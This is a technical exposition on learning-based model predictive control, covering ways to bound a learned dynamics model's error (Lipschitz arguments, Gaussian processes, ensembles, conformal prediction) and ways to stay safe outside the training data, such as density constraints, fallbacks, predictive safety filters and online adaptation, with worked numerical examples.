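Let e(z) be the model's error at the point z, which stacks the state and the input. If e has the Lipschitz constant L_e, an error measured at a data point zᵢ also limits the error nearby:

|e(z)| ≤ |e(zᵢ)| + L_e|z − zᵢ|.

If the model's error is 0.01 at a data point and has Lipschitz constant L_e = 0.05, it is at most 0.02 at a distance of 0.2 from that point and at most 0.11 at a distance of 2. Knuth and colleagues rely on this kind of argument for their trusted domain.

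The bound holds at any distance from the data if L_e is correct, but L_e is hard to find. It can't exceed the sum of the plant's and the network's Lipschitz constants, but the plant's constant is usually unknown, and the sum is far too large for a good model, whose error changes much less than either function. The steepest slope between pairs of measured errors gives only a lower limit on L_e. For example, an error of 0.01 sin(20πz) is zero at z = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so samples at those points give an estimated slope of zero, while the true constant is 0.63. If the plant's behaviour jumps, as when a robot's foot hits the ground, there may be no finite L_e.

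### Gaussian processes and safe exploration

Gaussian process regression gives a predicted error μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every point z. The designer chooses a kernel, a function that sets how closely the errors at two points are related. With common kernels, σ is small near the data and rises to a fixed value far away.

To turn σ into a bound, Koller and colleagues assume that the error function has a norm of at most B, where the norm measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel. If the measurement noise has the level λ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

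|e(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z), with β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

for all z at once. The number γ measures how much the samples could reveal about the function. With B = 5, λ = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, β is about 6.5. Most of this comes from B, which no experiment measures directly.

The bound holds for all z at once, which matters for control because it then covers whatever inputs the controller picks, including those it picks because of the bound.

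Koller and colleagues used this property to let a controller explore safely. They write the plant as a known prior model h plus the unknown error e. The prior model must be twice continuously differentiable, so a tanh network would qualify but a ReLU network would not. The controller predicts a sequence of ellipsoids that should contain the plant's state. Each prediction step works as follows:

1. Linearise h at the centre of the current ellipsoid and map the ellipsoid through the result.
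2. Shift it by μ and widen it by βσ, both calculated at the centre.
3. Widen it further to cover the linearisation error and the change in e across the ellipsoid, using Lipschitz constants.
4. Enclose everything in a new ellipsoid.

Including a feedback law in the predictions slows the ellipsoids' growth. The last ellipsoid must lie in a safe region where a known backup controller can keep the plant. If the solver finds no new plan, the controller follows the rest of the old one, which ends in that region. The plant then stays within its limits for all time with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability does not decrease as the controller replans, because the guarantee at every step depends on the same event, that the error bound holds everywhere.

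The team tested the scheme on a simulated pendulum balanced upright with limited torque. The controller started with 25 samples from the safe region and a linear prior model with too little mass and no friction. It then looked for points where σ was large but from which it could still return to the safe region. With a horizon of one step, it could barely leave that region. It gathered the most information with four steps. With five, the predicted uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that the controller became too cautious. The team used a fixed β of 2 instead of the theoretical value, which can be conservative, so the theorem does not strictly cover these runs.

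The result also depends on the kernel. In Schoellig and colleagues' example of a car on wavy terrain, a Gaussian process with a well-tuned kernel gave a wide uncertainty band across the gap in the data. With unsuitable kernel settings, the band was narrow and the prediction was wrong. Fitting a Gaussian process also typically takes time proportional to the cube of the number of samples, so doubling the data makes fitting take eight times as long.

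### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks, often five or so, that differ in their random starting weights or in the samples they train on. Training brings their predictions closer together where data are plentiful, but the predictions can differ elsewhere, so designers use their spread as a measure of uncertainty. Ensembles work with networks of any size and need little more than extra computing time.

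But several networks can make similar predictions even where all of them are wrong. In the earlier air drag example, a tanh network predicted a drag of about 9 where the true value was 36. Five such networks would all level off at a similar value, so their spread would be small even though each was off by about 27. They would also all learn any mistake in the training data, such as the wrongly scaled positions that caused errors in DINO-WM on the Wall task. Schoellig and colleagues still describe getting reliable uncertainty estimates from neural networks as a non-trivial problem.

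A designer can compare the spread with measured errors and scale it until it covers most of them. Conformal prediction makes this calibration precise.

### Conformal prediction on nine errors

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound without assuming anything about the network or the shape of the error distribution. The designer keeps some data out of training for calibration and calculates the model's error on each sample. For n errors and a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the kth smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

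Suppose the nine calibration errors are 0.003, 0.004, 0.006, 0.007, 0.009, 0.011, 0.012, 0.016 and 0.031. For α = 0.2, k is 8 and the bound is 0.016. A new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight and therefore within the bound. For α = 0.1, k is 9 and the bound is 0.031. For a 95% guarantee, α is 0.05 and k is 10, but there are only nine errors, so the bound is infinite.

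The counting argument requires the ten errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Even with exchangeable errors, the guarantee holds only on average, in two respects.

First, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a bound that is too small. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule to guard against this. With 200 calibration scores and α = 0.1, the ordinary rule takes the 181st smallest score. Taking the 196th instead keeps the miss rate below 10% for at least 90% of calibration sets.

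Second, the guarantee holds only on average across situations. If a tenth of a drone's data come from flight at full thrust, a bound with a 10% miss rate could fail every time the drone flies at full thrust.

### How the controller changes the data

Closed-loop control breaks exchangeability in two ways. First, successive states on a trajectory depend on each other, so their errors are not independent draws. Researchers can avoid this by treating each whole trajectory as one sample and using its largest error as the score. Second, the bound affects the errors it is meant to cover, because it sets the safety margin, which shapes the controller, and the controller determines which states and inputs occur.

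Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which this circularity makes a safe system unsafe. The plant is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, the model is dx/dt = u, and x must not fall below zero. The calibration runs start between 0 and 1 and apply the constant input −0.3 for two time units. x rises in every run, so every run is safe. In 90% of the runs, the model's error stays below 1.34.

The designer now uses 1.34 as the error bound in a new controller, which must keep x from falling at a rate greater than 0.5x. According to the model, this requires an input of at least 1.34 − 0.5x. But a positive input raises x in the model and lowers it in the real plant, so every run of the new controller crosses the limit within 0.75 time units. Until then the model's error is at least 2.5, so the bound fails in every run, although it held in 90% of the calibration runs.

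This model gets the sign of the input's effect wrong, an error that a basic test with varied inputs would reveal. Less extreme models can fail for the same reason when their error depends on the input and the new controller uses inputs that were rare during calibration.

### Conformal MPC with system level synthesis

Srinivasan and colleagues try to make conformal bounds usable outside the training data by giving nearby calibration points more weight. They first train the dynamics network and then a second network, which outputs a matrix Σ(z) describing the expected spread of the errors at z. Its training loss is

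½(eᵀΣ⁻¹e + ln det Σ).

The first term penalises a spread that is too small for the observed error, and the second penalises one that is needlessly large.

For a planned point z, each calibration error eᵢ at a point zᵢ then receives a score and a weight:

sᵢ = √(eᵢᵀΣ(z)⁻¹eᵢ), wᵢ = ρ^|z − zᵢ|, with ρ between 0 and 1.

The unknown error at z gets an infinite score and the weight 1. The bound q is the smallest score for which all scores up to and including q carry at least a fraction 1 − α of the total weight. The predicted error set is the ellipsoid of all e with √(eᵀΣ(z)⁻¹e) ≤ q. It can be long in directions where the model tends to have larger errors and narrow in others.

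Every score uses the matrix at the planned point, so multiplying that matrix by a constant leaves the ellipsoid unchanged. The second network therefore affects only the ellipsoid's shape, while the weighted calibration errors determine the ellipsoid's size.

The method can fail to detect that the system is far from the calibration data. It allows a miss rate of α = 0.1/15, or about 0.0067, at each of the 15 steps in the horizon, so the bound becomes infinite only if the calibration weights add up to less than 149. For the car, ρ was 0.97 and there were usually 10,000 calibration points. If all of these points lay 100 units away, their weights would still add up to about 475, and the method would return a finite bound based on errors from a completely different region. A smaller ρ would make the bound depend more on nearby points but could make it infinite too often to be useful.

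The planner then has to turn the ellipsoids into margins. System level synthesis does this by optimising the plant's response to errors directly, instead of the feedback gains that produce the response. Let the matrices Φx(k, j) and Φu(k, j) describe how an error at step j changes the state and the input at step k. Along a linearised plan they must satisfy

Φx(k+1, j) = AₖΦx(k, j) + BₖΦu(k, j), Φx(j+1, j) = Vⱼ,

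where Vⱼ maps the unit ball onto the error ellipsoid at step j. These equations are linear in the unknown matrices, so for a fixed plan the search for the best response is convex. In terms of feedback gains it would not be, because the effect of an error after several steps contains products of gains.

In the earlier tightening example, with the model 1.1x + u and errors of at most 0.01, a fixed feedback law let the deviation reach almost 0.1. A planner that can choose the response would do better by cancelling each error at the next step with an input of at most 0.011, so the deviation never exceeds 0.01.

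After each step, the controller adds the newly observed error to the calibration set.

### The coverage gap

Weighting does not restore exchangeability, so the guarantee includes a correction. The probability that the error at z lies in its ellipsoid is at least 1 − α minus a coverage gap. The gap depends on the total-variation distance between score distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. To calculate it, Srinivasan and colleagues assume smoothness: the distance between the score distributions at two points is at most a constant ε times the distance between the points. Their theorem then states that

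coverage gap ≤ 2ε(w̃₁d₁ + w̃₂d₂ + … + w̃ₙdₙ),

where dᵢ is the distance from z to the ith calibration point and w̃ᵢ is that point's share of the total weight. A further term, 2ε times the largest axis of the tube, covers the fact that the plant may be anywhere in the tube rather than exactly on the plan.

The correction can easily exceed the miss rate. If ε is 0.05 and the calibration points are all one unit away, the gap is about 0.1 per step. Over 15 steps the gaps add up to 1.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Even without the tube term, ε would have to be below about 0.03 for the guarantee to be above zero. On a real plant, a designer could not directly measure ε outside the data.

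The smoothness assumption is also stronger than it looks. Srinivasan and colleagues take the plant to be deterministic, so the error at a fixed state and input is a single number. Distributions concentrated on two different numbers are at a total-variation distance of 1, however close the numbers are, so the assumption fails for neighbouring points with different errors. It can hold only if something such as noise spreads the scores out. Their test cars don't fit the assumption well either, because an extra steering effect switches on abruptly at the edge of the training data.

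### Simulated results

When a simulated car stayed inside the training region, the one-step errors lay within the ellipsoids more than 99.33% of the time, as intended. All ten runs succeeded, but so did ten runs of plain MPC without margins.

In a second test, the team trained the model only on positions at least 6 m to either side of the obstacle's centre line, then drove the car within 5 m of that line. The first errors lay outside their ellipsoids. Later errors gradually came to fall inside as new observations entered the calibration set. This happened faster when the set started small, because each new observation then counted for more. The bound therefore failed when the car first left the region covered by the training data.

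In the runs described earlier, each controller made ten attempts with each vehicle. Plain MPC failed twice on the car and six times on the quadcopter. The full method never failed on the car and failed twice on the quadcopter, once because of a numerical breakdown without a collision. If both controllers were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in six on the quadcopter and almost half the time on the car. The model's average error on the car was almost the same for both controllers, but the full method stayed further from the obstacle. Its closest distance to the obstacle's centre averaged 1.46 m, compared with 1.32 m for plain MPC.

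The planner takes 222 ms per plan, but the quadcopter's model uses time steps of 50 ms, so the planner would need to be over four times faster to keep up with a real quadcopter.

Avoiding a gap in the training data can help more than bounding the model's error inside it. In another test, the training data had a circular gap with a radius of 1 m. The team added a penalty for moving away from calibration points, and the car took a longer path, mostly around the gap. The average prediction error fell from 0.028 to 0.0034, with no increase in solution time.

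### What repeated replanning does to the guarantee

Suppose the coverage gap is zero, so that the calibration data match the situation perfectly. Each ellipsoid may still miss with probability 0.1/15. For a single plan of 15 steps, the possible misses add up to 0.1, which gives a 90% guarantee. But an MPC controller solves a new problem at every step, and each solve adds another possible miss. After R solves, the theorem guarantees safety with probability

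1 − R × 0.1/15.

| Solves | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|
| 15 | 90% |
| 75 | 50% |
| 120 | 20% |
| 150 | 0% |

With time steps of 50 ms, the guarantee reaches zero after 7.5 seconds of flight.

The drone won't necessarily crash, because adding up the miss probabilities is a worst-case calculation and an error outside its ellipsoid usually causes no collision. But the less pessimistic assumption that misses are independent doesn't restore the guarantee, since the probability of having none in 150 solves would be about 37%.

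A stricter miss rate needs more data. A 90% guarantee for one hour of flight would cover 72,000 solves, so the miss probability for each solve could be at most about 1.4 in a million. The calibration weights would have to add up to about 720,000, but the team had 30,000 calibration points for the quadcopter. The Gaussian process bound does not weaken as the number of solves grows, because it holds at all points at once, but it needs the much stronger assumption about the norm.

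### Changing the controller within a shift budget

One way to deal with the circularity is to limit how much each new controller can change the errors. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do this in episodes. In each episode they run the current controller, which has the margin r, on many trajectories and calculate a conformal bound q from the results. The next controller needs a new margin r′, and changing the margin changes the errors. If the largest error on a trajectory changes by at most κ per unit of change in the margin, the new margin is valid when

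r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

The second term is the shift budget. With r = 1, q = 0.6 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid margin is 0.69. Using 0.6 would ignore the possibility that a controller with a smaller margin causes larger errors. If κ is below 1/3 and the sampling errors shrink, the margins converge to a value that matches the errors that occur when the controller uses it.

Calculating κ requires Lipschitz constants for the plant, the model and the controller, so the method again depends on the assumption that conformal prediction was meant to avoid. The calculated κ also grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. Estimating the sensitivity from data can give a smaller value, but with some loss of confidence.

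The team tested the method in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, using κ = 0.3 and 200 calibration runs per episode. The margin was meant to cover the model's error in 90% of runs, and it did so in 99.8%. Recalibrating in every episode without a shift budget covered the error in 87.2% of runs, and calibrating only once covered it in 66.8%. All three controllers kept every run safe, so the experiment shows that the budget makes the bound valid but not that it prevents collisions.

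These controllers choose one input at a time, using formulas for safety or stability instead of planning over a horizon. Extending the method to MPC with a neural network model would be difficult, because a slightly larger margin can switch the best plan from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right. The input then jumps, so no finite κ describes the change.

The approach comes from a related problem, in which pedestrians react to the car whose planner predicts their paths. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), a bound calibrated once covered the pedestrian's path in almost no runs. Recalibrating without a budget did equally badly in the early episodes but recovered later, while recalibrating with a budget met the 90% target throughout.

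Other methods require the designer to know in advance how large the shift can be. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the conformal bound so that it holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. If the shift is at most 0.05 in total-variation distance, a bound with a 5% miss rate on the calibration data has a miss rate of at most 10% after the shift.

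### Correcting the bound online

Online conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the errors arise, except that they are bounded. It adjusts the bound q after each observed error:

- If the error exceeded q, increase q by η(1 − α).
- If it did not, decrease q by ηα.

Here η is a step size. With α = 0.1, one increase in q offsets nine decreases, so q settles where about one error in ten exceeds it. After K updates with a constant step size, the share of errors within the bound differs from 1 − α by at most (B + η)/(ηK), where B is the largest possible error. This limit holds even if the controller's own choices cause the errors.

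An MPC controller needs a bound for its whole horizon but can check it only after the horizon has passed. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, therefore keep a separate bound for each step of the horizon and update them in turn. Their score is the largest error accumulated over any part of the past horizon, and they can calculate it without measuring the state's rate of change. To convert this score into a limit on the disturbance at each instant, they assume a known limit on how fast the disturbance changes. They also assume that the planning problem always has a solution, however large the bound becomes.

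The method was tested on a simulated quadcopter in wind, with a neural network that kept learning in flight and a tube MPC controller with a ten-step horizon. The conformal bound covered the true disturbance 98.8% of the time, against a target of 90%, and the quadcopter passed through a narrow gap between two obstacles. With a disturbance observer, a standard estimator, the bound covered the disturbance only 50% of the time and the quadcopter hit an obstacle. With the network's learning turned off, the conformal bound grew to match the larger errors and still covered the disturbance 94% of the time, but the tube no longer fitted through the gap.

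The theorem explains little of this success. The five-second flight had 20 updates per second, shared among ten bounds, so each bound changed at most ten times. Even with a step size as large as the largest possible score, the theorem guarantees only that coverage after ten updates is within 20 percentage points of the target.

The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, not any particular moment. If a drone spends nine-tenths of its time in calm air, its bound could be correct there and wrong in every gust, and the guarantee would still hold. When conditions change suddenly, the bound misses several times before it is large enough. For example, if q is 0.1, η is 0.1 and the scores jump to 0.5, each miss raises q by 0.09, so q is large enough only after five misses. With ten bounds that take turns at 20 updates per second, this takes about 2.5 seconds.

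## What can the controller do when it leaves the data?

An error bound limits how far the plant may stray from a plan, but the controller needs another strategy where the bound no longer holds or is too wide to be useful. The four main options are to keep the plant near the training data, switch to a fallback when conditions look unfamiliar, check before applying each input that the plant can still reach a safe state afterward, or update the model during operation.

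### Staying close to the data

The mildest way to keep plans near the training data is to add a penalty λd(z) to the objective the controller minimizes, where d(z) is the distance from a planned state-input pair z to the nearest training point. A plan can still leave the data if its predicted gain exceeds the penalty, and a wrong model can predict a gain of any size. A hard limit d(z) ≤ r, as in the trusted domain described earlier, rules out these plans whatever their predicted gain.

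In process engineering, a model's validity domain is the region that its training data cover. Engineers can add the boundary of this region to the optimisation as a constraint. Suppose a reactor has run at 300 to 400 K with a feed of 1 to 5 litres per minute, and its operators always raised the two together. A box with these limits would permit 400 K at 1 litre per minute, a combination that never occurred. The convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the data, excludes this combination. But if the reactor has run at only two operating points, the hull also includes everything between them, where there are no data. A density model avoids both problems by fitting a function P(x, u) of the state x and input u that is high where recordings are common and low where they are rare. The optimisation then includes the constraint P(x, u) ≥ c at every planned step, where c is a chosen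 threshold.

This still doesn't ensure that the plant can remain near the data after the plan ends. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, construct a case in which a density limit fails although the controller knows both the plant and the data distribution exactly. For a planning horizon of three steps, their example works as follows. A vehicle moves between whole-number positions from −3 to 3, starts at 0 and earns a reward for moving right. The data consist of eight equally large groups:

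- moves to the right from 0, 1 and 2 (three groups)
- moves to the left from 0, −1 and −2 (three groups)
- staying at −3 (one group)
- 100 different inputs at position 3, each with 1/800 of all the data (one group).

With the limit c = 1/8, the planner at 0 finds three permitted moves to the right and takes the first. From there the data contain only further moves to the right, which lead to 3, where no input has a density above 1/800. A planner with a four-step horizon would detect the problem, but for any horizon, a longer version of the example produces the same failure.

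A Lyapunov density model (LDM) looks beyond the horizon. For each state and input, it gives the lowest data density that the plant will encounter if it continues in the best possible way. Writing this value as D, it satisfies

D(x, u) = min( P(x, u), max over u′ of D(f(x, u), u′) ).

The calculation starts with D = P and applies the formula repeatedly. In the example, the first update lowers D to 1/800 for the move from 2 to 3, the second for the move from 1 to 2, and the third for the move from 0 to 1. D remains 1/8 for the move left from 0 because the vehicle can stay at −3 forever, so a planner that requires D ≥ 1/8 goes left. The states and inputs with D ≥ c form a control invariant set in which the constraint is the edge of the data instead of a physical limit.

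The size of this set depends on how the plant was controlled while the data were recorded. Kang and colleagues calculated it for a simple system that spirals outwards without control. Only a very small part of the region where the data were densest was invariant when the inputs were random, but most of it was when a noisy stabilising controller chose them. Recording under a stabilising controller conflicts with the need for varied inputs in system identification.

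For larger problems, Kang and colleagues train neural networks to represent P and D. They tested this method on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and blood glucose control. MPC without a constraint rarely succeeded. In all three tasks, the LDM constraint gave a higher median reward over five training runs than a plain density limit or a limit on ensemble disagreement. Each method used the threshold that worked best for it, which a designer would not know beforehand. With the constraint's strictness set to 0 on a scale from 0 to 100, the hopper fell over. At 50 it hopped to its target, and at 100 it stood still.

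Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, notes that a learned LDM can itself suffer from distribution shift. Discounting the future by a factor γ per step during training also weakens the guarantee. Even with no other errors, the guaranteed density after t steps falls to c raised to the power γ⁻ᵗ. For c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is about 0.002 after 100 steps.

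The model can also be inaccurate where the density is high, as the wrongly scaled positions in DINO-WM's training data showed. If the plant reaches a state where every input has a density below c, no input satisfies the constraint, and the controller needs some other response.

### Detecting unfamiliar behaviour and falling back

A controller can use the network while conditions look normal and switch to a more cautious method when they do not. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) presents such a controller, SODA-MPC, for a car approaching a pedestrian. The network models the pedestrian, while the dynamics of the plant, the car itself, are known.

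Ten small networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the last 14 positions. The controller measures their disagreement as the spectral norm of the covariance matrix of the ten predictions. Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold at the 97th smallest of 100 disagreement scores from normal pedestrians, which gives a false alarm rate of about 4%.

The car normally plans around the networks' average prediction, but after an alarm it stops using their predictions and plans around every position the pedestrian could reach at a top speed of 4.5 m/s. This fallback is safe but restrictive, since after one second those positions fill a circle 9 m across, wider than the 7.2 m road. The car repeats the check about every 0.2 seconds and returns to normal planning when the disagreement falls.

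In simulation, ten pedestrians crossed normally and ten ran straight at the car after 1.3 seconds. SODA-MPC never hit anyone and got past the pedestrian in 60% of the normal runs. With the networks alone, the car got past in 70% of the normal runs but hit running pedestrians. With the fallback alone, it avoided collisions but consistently failed to reach its goal. An earlier controller that adds a conformal margin to the predictions also got past in 60% of the normal runs, but it hit running pedestrians because its margin was based on normal behaviour.

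The detector raised a false alarm in 12 of 270 checks (4.4%), close to the intended rate. After the behaviour changed, it failed to detect the change in 20 of 230 checks (8.7%). All the misses came in the first two checks after the change, so in every run the alarm was about half a second late. A car at 10 m/s travels about 5 m in that time. Conformal calibration limits only the false alarm rate, because the calibration data contain no abnormal behaviour from which to estimate the miss rate.

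A low false alarm rate per check can still lead to frequent false alarms. Contreras and colleagues also applied the detector to Trajectron++, a large network for predicting traffic, and flagged a pedestrian's whole trajectory if any single check exceeded the threshold. The detector wrongly flagged 13.9% of 6,230 normal trajectories and missed 8.3% of 230 abnormal ones.

This design would be harder to use with a learned plant model for two reasons. The detector scores what a pedestrian has already done, whereas similar scores did little better than guessing on optimised plans. The fallback also needs a description of the plant that stays valid when the network fails. SODA-MPC can use a pedestrian's top speed, but a drone whose own dynamics have changed may have no equivalent.

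### Checking every input for a way out

A predictive safety filter does not wait for an alarm. It receives an input u_des from any other controller, such as a neural network in training or a human driver, and solves an MPC problem with a different cost:

minimise |u(0) − u_des|²

subject to the usual MPC conditions, including that the prediction ends in the terminal set T. The filter then applies u(0). If u_des is the start of some permitted plan, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that leaves a way out. The rest of the plan is the backup trajectory, which leads to T.

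With a longer horizon, the filter can intervene less. Consider again the model 2x + u, with inputs between −1 and 1, states between −2 and 2, and T from −0.5 to 0.5. At x = 0.6, a learning controller proposes u = 0.5. The next state would be 1.7, which satisfies the state limit but lies outside the largest invariant set, from −1 to 1. With a horizon of two steps, the filter changes the input to −0.45. The next state is then 0.75, from which the input −1 leads to 0.5, the edge of T. With three steps the filter allows −0.325, and with ten almost −0.2, the largest input that keeps the next state in the invariant set.

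A guard that checks only one step ahead could accept the original proposal. *System-level Safety Guard* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of check, although its method extends to more steps. The method accounts for bounded errors in the network, the sensors and the actuators.

If the filter finds no plan at the next step, the controller follows the rest of the last backup trajectory and then switches to the terminal controller, which keeps the plant safe forever if the model is exact. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed the filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* as a way to make any reinforcement learning algorithm safe without changing it. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) notes that safety often needs only a short horizon. For example, a car's controller can quickly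 check whether the car could still brake, but planning a comfortable drive requires looking much further ahead.

Schoellig and colleagues compare this filter with two alternatives. Reachability methods calculate nearly the largest possible safe set in advance, but are practical only for plants with few states. Barrier functions describe a safe set with a formula and need only a one-step check, but suitable formulas are hard to find for nonlinear plants. The predictive filter needs only a small terminal set, but must solve an optimisation problem at every step. A variant called model predictive shielding takes less computation because it simulates one fixed backup controller instead of optimising the trajectory.

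### The filter needs a model too

The main objection is that the backup trajectory is itself a prediction, so if the model is wrong, the filter may approve an input from which the plant can't recover. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make a filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the plant back to states where the filter works. For their probabilistic filter, Wabersich and colleagues assume that the model error stays within a known set for all states and inputs, but data alone cannot provide such a bound.

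A filter can work with a much coarser model than a controller that has to perform well. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s could brake at 5 m/s² and stop in 40 m. A filter that assumes only 4 m/s² would intervene 50 m from the wall. Its assumed braking rate is 20% too low, so it brakes earlier than necessary. The designer needs only a braking rate that the car can always achieve, not an accurate model of the tyres. Assuming a lower rate makes the filter intervene earlier, and on ice even 4 m/s² could be too high.

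For many plants there is no such simple worst case. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) therefore also learn the filter's model in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*. They train five networks that each predict the next state and its uncertainty. For each network, the filter calculates a tube of ellipsoids around the backup trajectory. It accepts an input only if all five tubes stay within the limits and end in the terminal set. If no such plan exists, the controller follows the previous one. After N failures in a row, where N is the horizon, the filter softens the limits.

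The proof assumes that the ensemble's tubes contain the plant's true path and that a safe controller exists throughout the terminal set. In practice, the team builds the terminal set from states visited by a simple safe controller, then gradually enlarges it to the convex hull of all states where the filter found a plan. This hull may include unsafe states, so the proof does not strictly apply to the program they ran.

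The team tested the filter on a simulated pendulum, a pole on a cart, a two-joint arm and a drone, each with 8,000 initial samples, or less than three minutes of operation. The filter allowed significantly fewer violations during training than five other safe-learning algorithms, but its final reward was slightly lower than the best of theirs. It usually failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst run on the arm it failed in about 39%.

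Gronauer and colleagues then added to each network a physical model whose parameters were 20% off. Violations fell about tenfold, to zero on the pendulum and nearly zero on the drone, with no loss of reward. This supports using a coarse model, but it doesn't test a conservative bound, because the uncertainty still came from the networks. The remaining violations show that the filter didn't make learning fully safe. Computation also limited the team to networks with at most 20 units per layer and to limits on two state variables.

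### Updating the model during operation

The controller can also train its model on data it collects in unfamiliar conditions. Only this one of the four responses improves the predictions, and it suits plants that change over time through wear, wind or a new payload. *T2S-MPC* (Shen, Wang and Shi, 2026) adds an online network to a physical model, with two changes to the usual method. The network receives sines and cosines of the current time as extra inputs, so it can represent a repeating disturbance. Its last layer learns every ten control steps from the latest data, while the other layers learn every 25 steps from a random sample of all the data so far. The slower updates are meant to prevent the network from fitting only the most recent data.

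They tested this on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover in one vertical plane under a sideways disturbance. The table shows its average distance from the target over ten runs.

| Model | Steadily growing disturbance | Periodic disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model only | 2.6 cm | 3.8 cm |
| With an ordinary online network | 2.2 cm | 3.4 cm |
| With two update rates | 1.6 cm | 3.2 cm |
| With time as an input | 2.3 cm | 2.7 cm |
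| With both | 1.5 cm | 2.3 cm |

The two update rates account for nearly all the improvement under the growing disturbance, while the time input accounts for more of it under the periodic one. Adaptation does not always help. In four of six further tests with periodic disturbances, the ordinary online network did 3% to 8% worse than the physical model alone, although differences this small may be due to chance. A network that learns from the recent past can lag behind a disturbance that keeps reversing.

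Each update took about one second on a laptop, but the fast updates were due every 0.2 seconds. The simulation could pause during each update, while a real quadrotor would need either less frequent updates or a computer about five times faster.

New data do not help if the robot cannot act on them. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *TAMPC*, using robots that push a block or insert a peg and can detect obstacles only by touch. The training data contain no obstacles. When the prediction error stays well above its usual level for several steps, the controller adds to the original model a Gaussian process fitted only to data from the unfamiliar situation. If the robot then barely moves, the controller assumes it is trapped. It steers the robot back towards familiar states or towards states where it could move freely, depending on which works better, and later avoids similar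 actions near the trap. The method succeeded in at least 60% of attempts on every task, while adaptive control and reinforcement learning never succeeded. However, the controller detects a wall only after the robot touches it, so the method is unsafe for a fast car, though a slow robot arm can survive the contact.

### What an update does to earlier guarantees

Stability and safety proofs apply to a particular set of weights. If an update changes the model from 2x + u to 2.2x + u, with inputs between −1 and 1, the largest state that the controller can hold falls from 1 to 0.83. A plant at 0.9 is then safe according to the old model but beyond recovery according to the new one. If the new model is right, the plant was already beyond recovery before the update.

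An update also breaks the proof of recursive feasibility, because the optimiser checked the shifted plan with the old weights. If both models are within w of the plant, their one-step predictions differ by at most 2w, and the designer can widen the margins to allow for this. Alternatively, the controller can follow its old backup trajectory until it finds a plan with the new model. This is safe as long as the old error bound still holds, which it may not if the plant has changed. The designer must also recheck any stability condition on the weights and recalibrate any bounds derived from the old model's errors.

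One way to avoid these problems is to separate safety from performance. Wabersich and colleagues cite an earlier MPC method that guarantees safety deterministically and uses statistical learning only to improve performance. The learned model can then change freely, but the safety margins stay as wide as they were at the start.

### What each response needs in advance

| Response | What the designer must know or have | How it fails |
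|---|---|---|
| Staying close | a density threshold, and data that the plant can remain within | the model is wrong inside the data, or the task lies outside them |
| Detector and fallback | examples of normal behaviour, and a fallback that works without the network | the networks agree on a wrong prediction, or the alarm comes too late |
| Safety filter | a model with a valid error bound, and a terminal set with a safe controller | the bound is wrong, or so wide that the filter blocks the task |
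| Online adaptation | time to learn, and inputs that reveal the change | the plant changes faster than the model, or fails before it has learned |

The table also suggests when each response is suitable. Staying close to the data requires no knowledge of conditions outside it, so this response suits a plant whose task lies within the data, such as a reactor that repeats known batches. A fallback or a filter can protect the plant outside the data, but it needs a fact that does not come from the network, such as a pedestrian's top speed or a minimum braking rate. Adaptation can work without such a fact if the first mistakes are harmless. If they are not, the controller needs a filter or a fallback while it learns.

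## What changes when a network replaces the optimiser too?

Most of the controllers described so far solve an optimisation problem at every sampling instant. Approximate MPC instead runs a network trained to imitate the optimiser. This is much faster, but the network adds its own error to the model's.

### Learning from solved examples

The designer proceeds in four steps:

1. Choose many states for which the MPC problem has a solution.
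2. Solve the problem offline for each state and record the first input.
3. Train a network to reproduce the recorded inputs from the states.
4. Run only the network on the plant.

In the example with the model 2x + u and a horizon of two steps, the function to learn is simple. The best first input is −1.625x, cut off at −1 and 1, for all states between −0.875 and 0.875. A network with two ReLU units represents it almost exactly:

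u = 1 − 1.625 max(0, x + 0.615) + 1.625 max(0, x − 0.615).

If the model and the limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, the function consists of linear pieces. Explicit MPC computes these pieces offline and stores them in a table, but in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of limits. A cruise controller in *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (2025) needed 348 pieces for a horizon of just five steps. A network only approximates the function, but its evaluation time doesn't depend on the number of training examples. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* traces this use of networks to the 1990s and lists later applications in chemical plants, robot arms and power converters.

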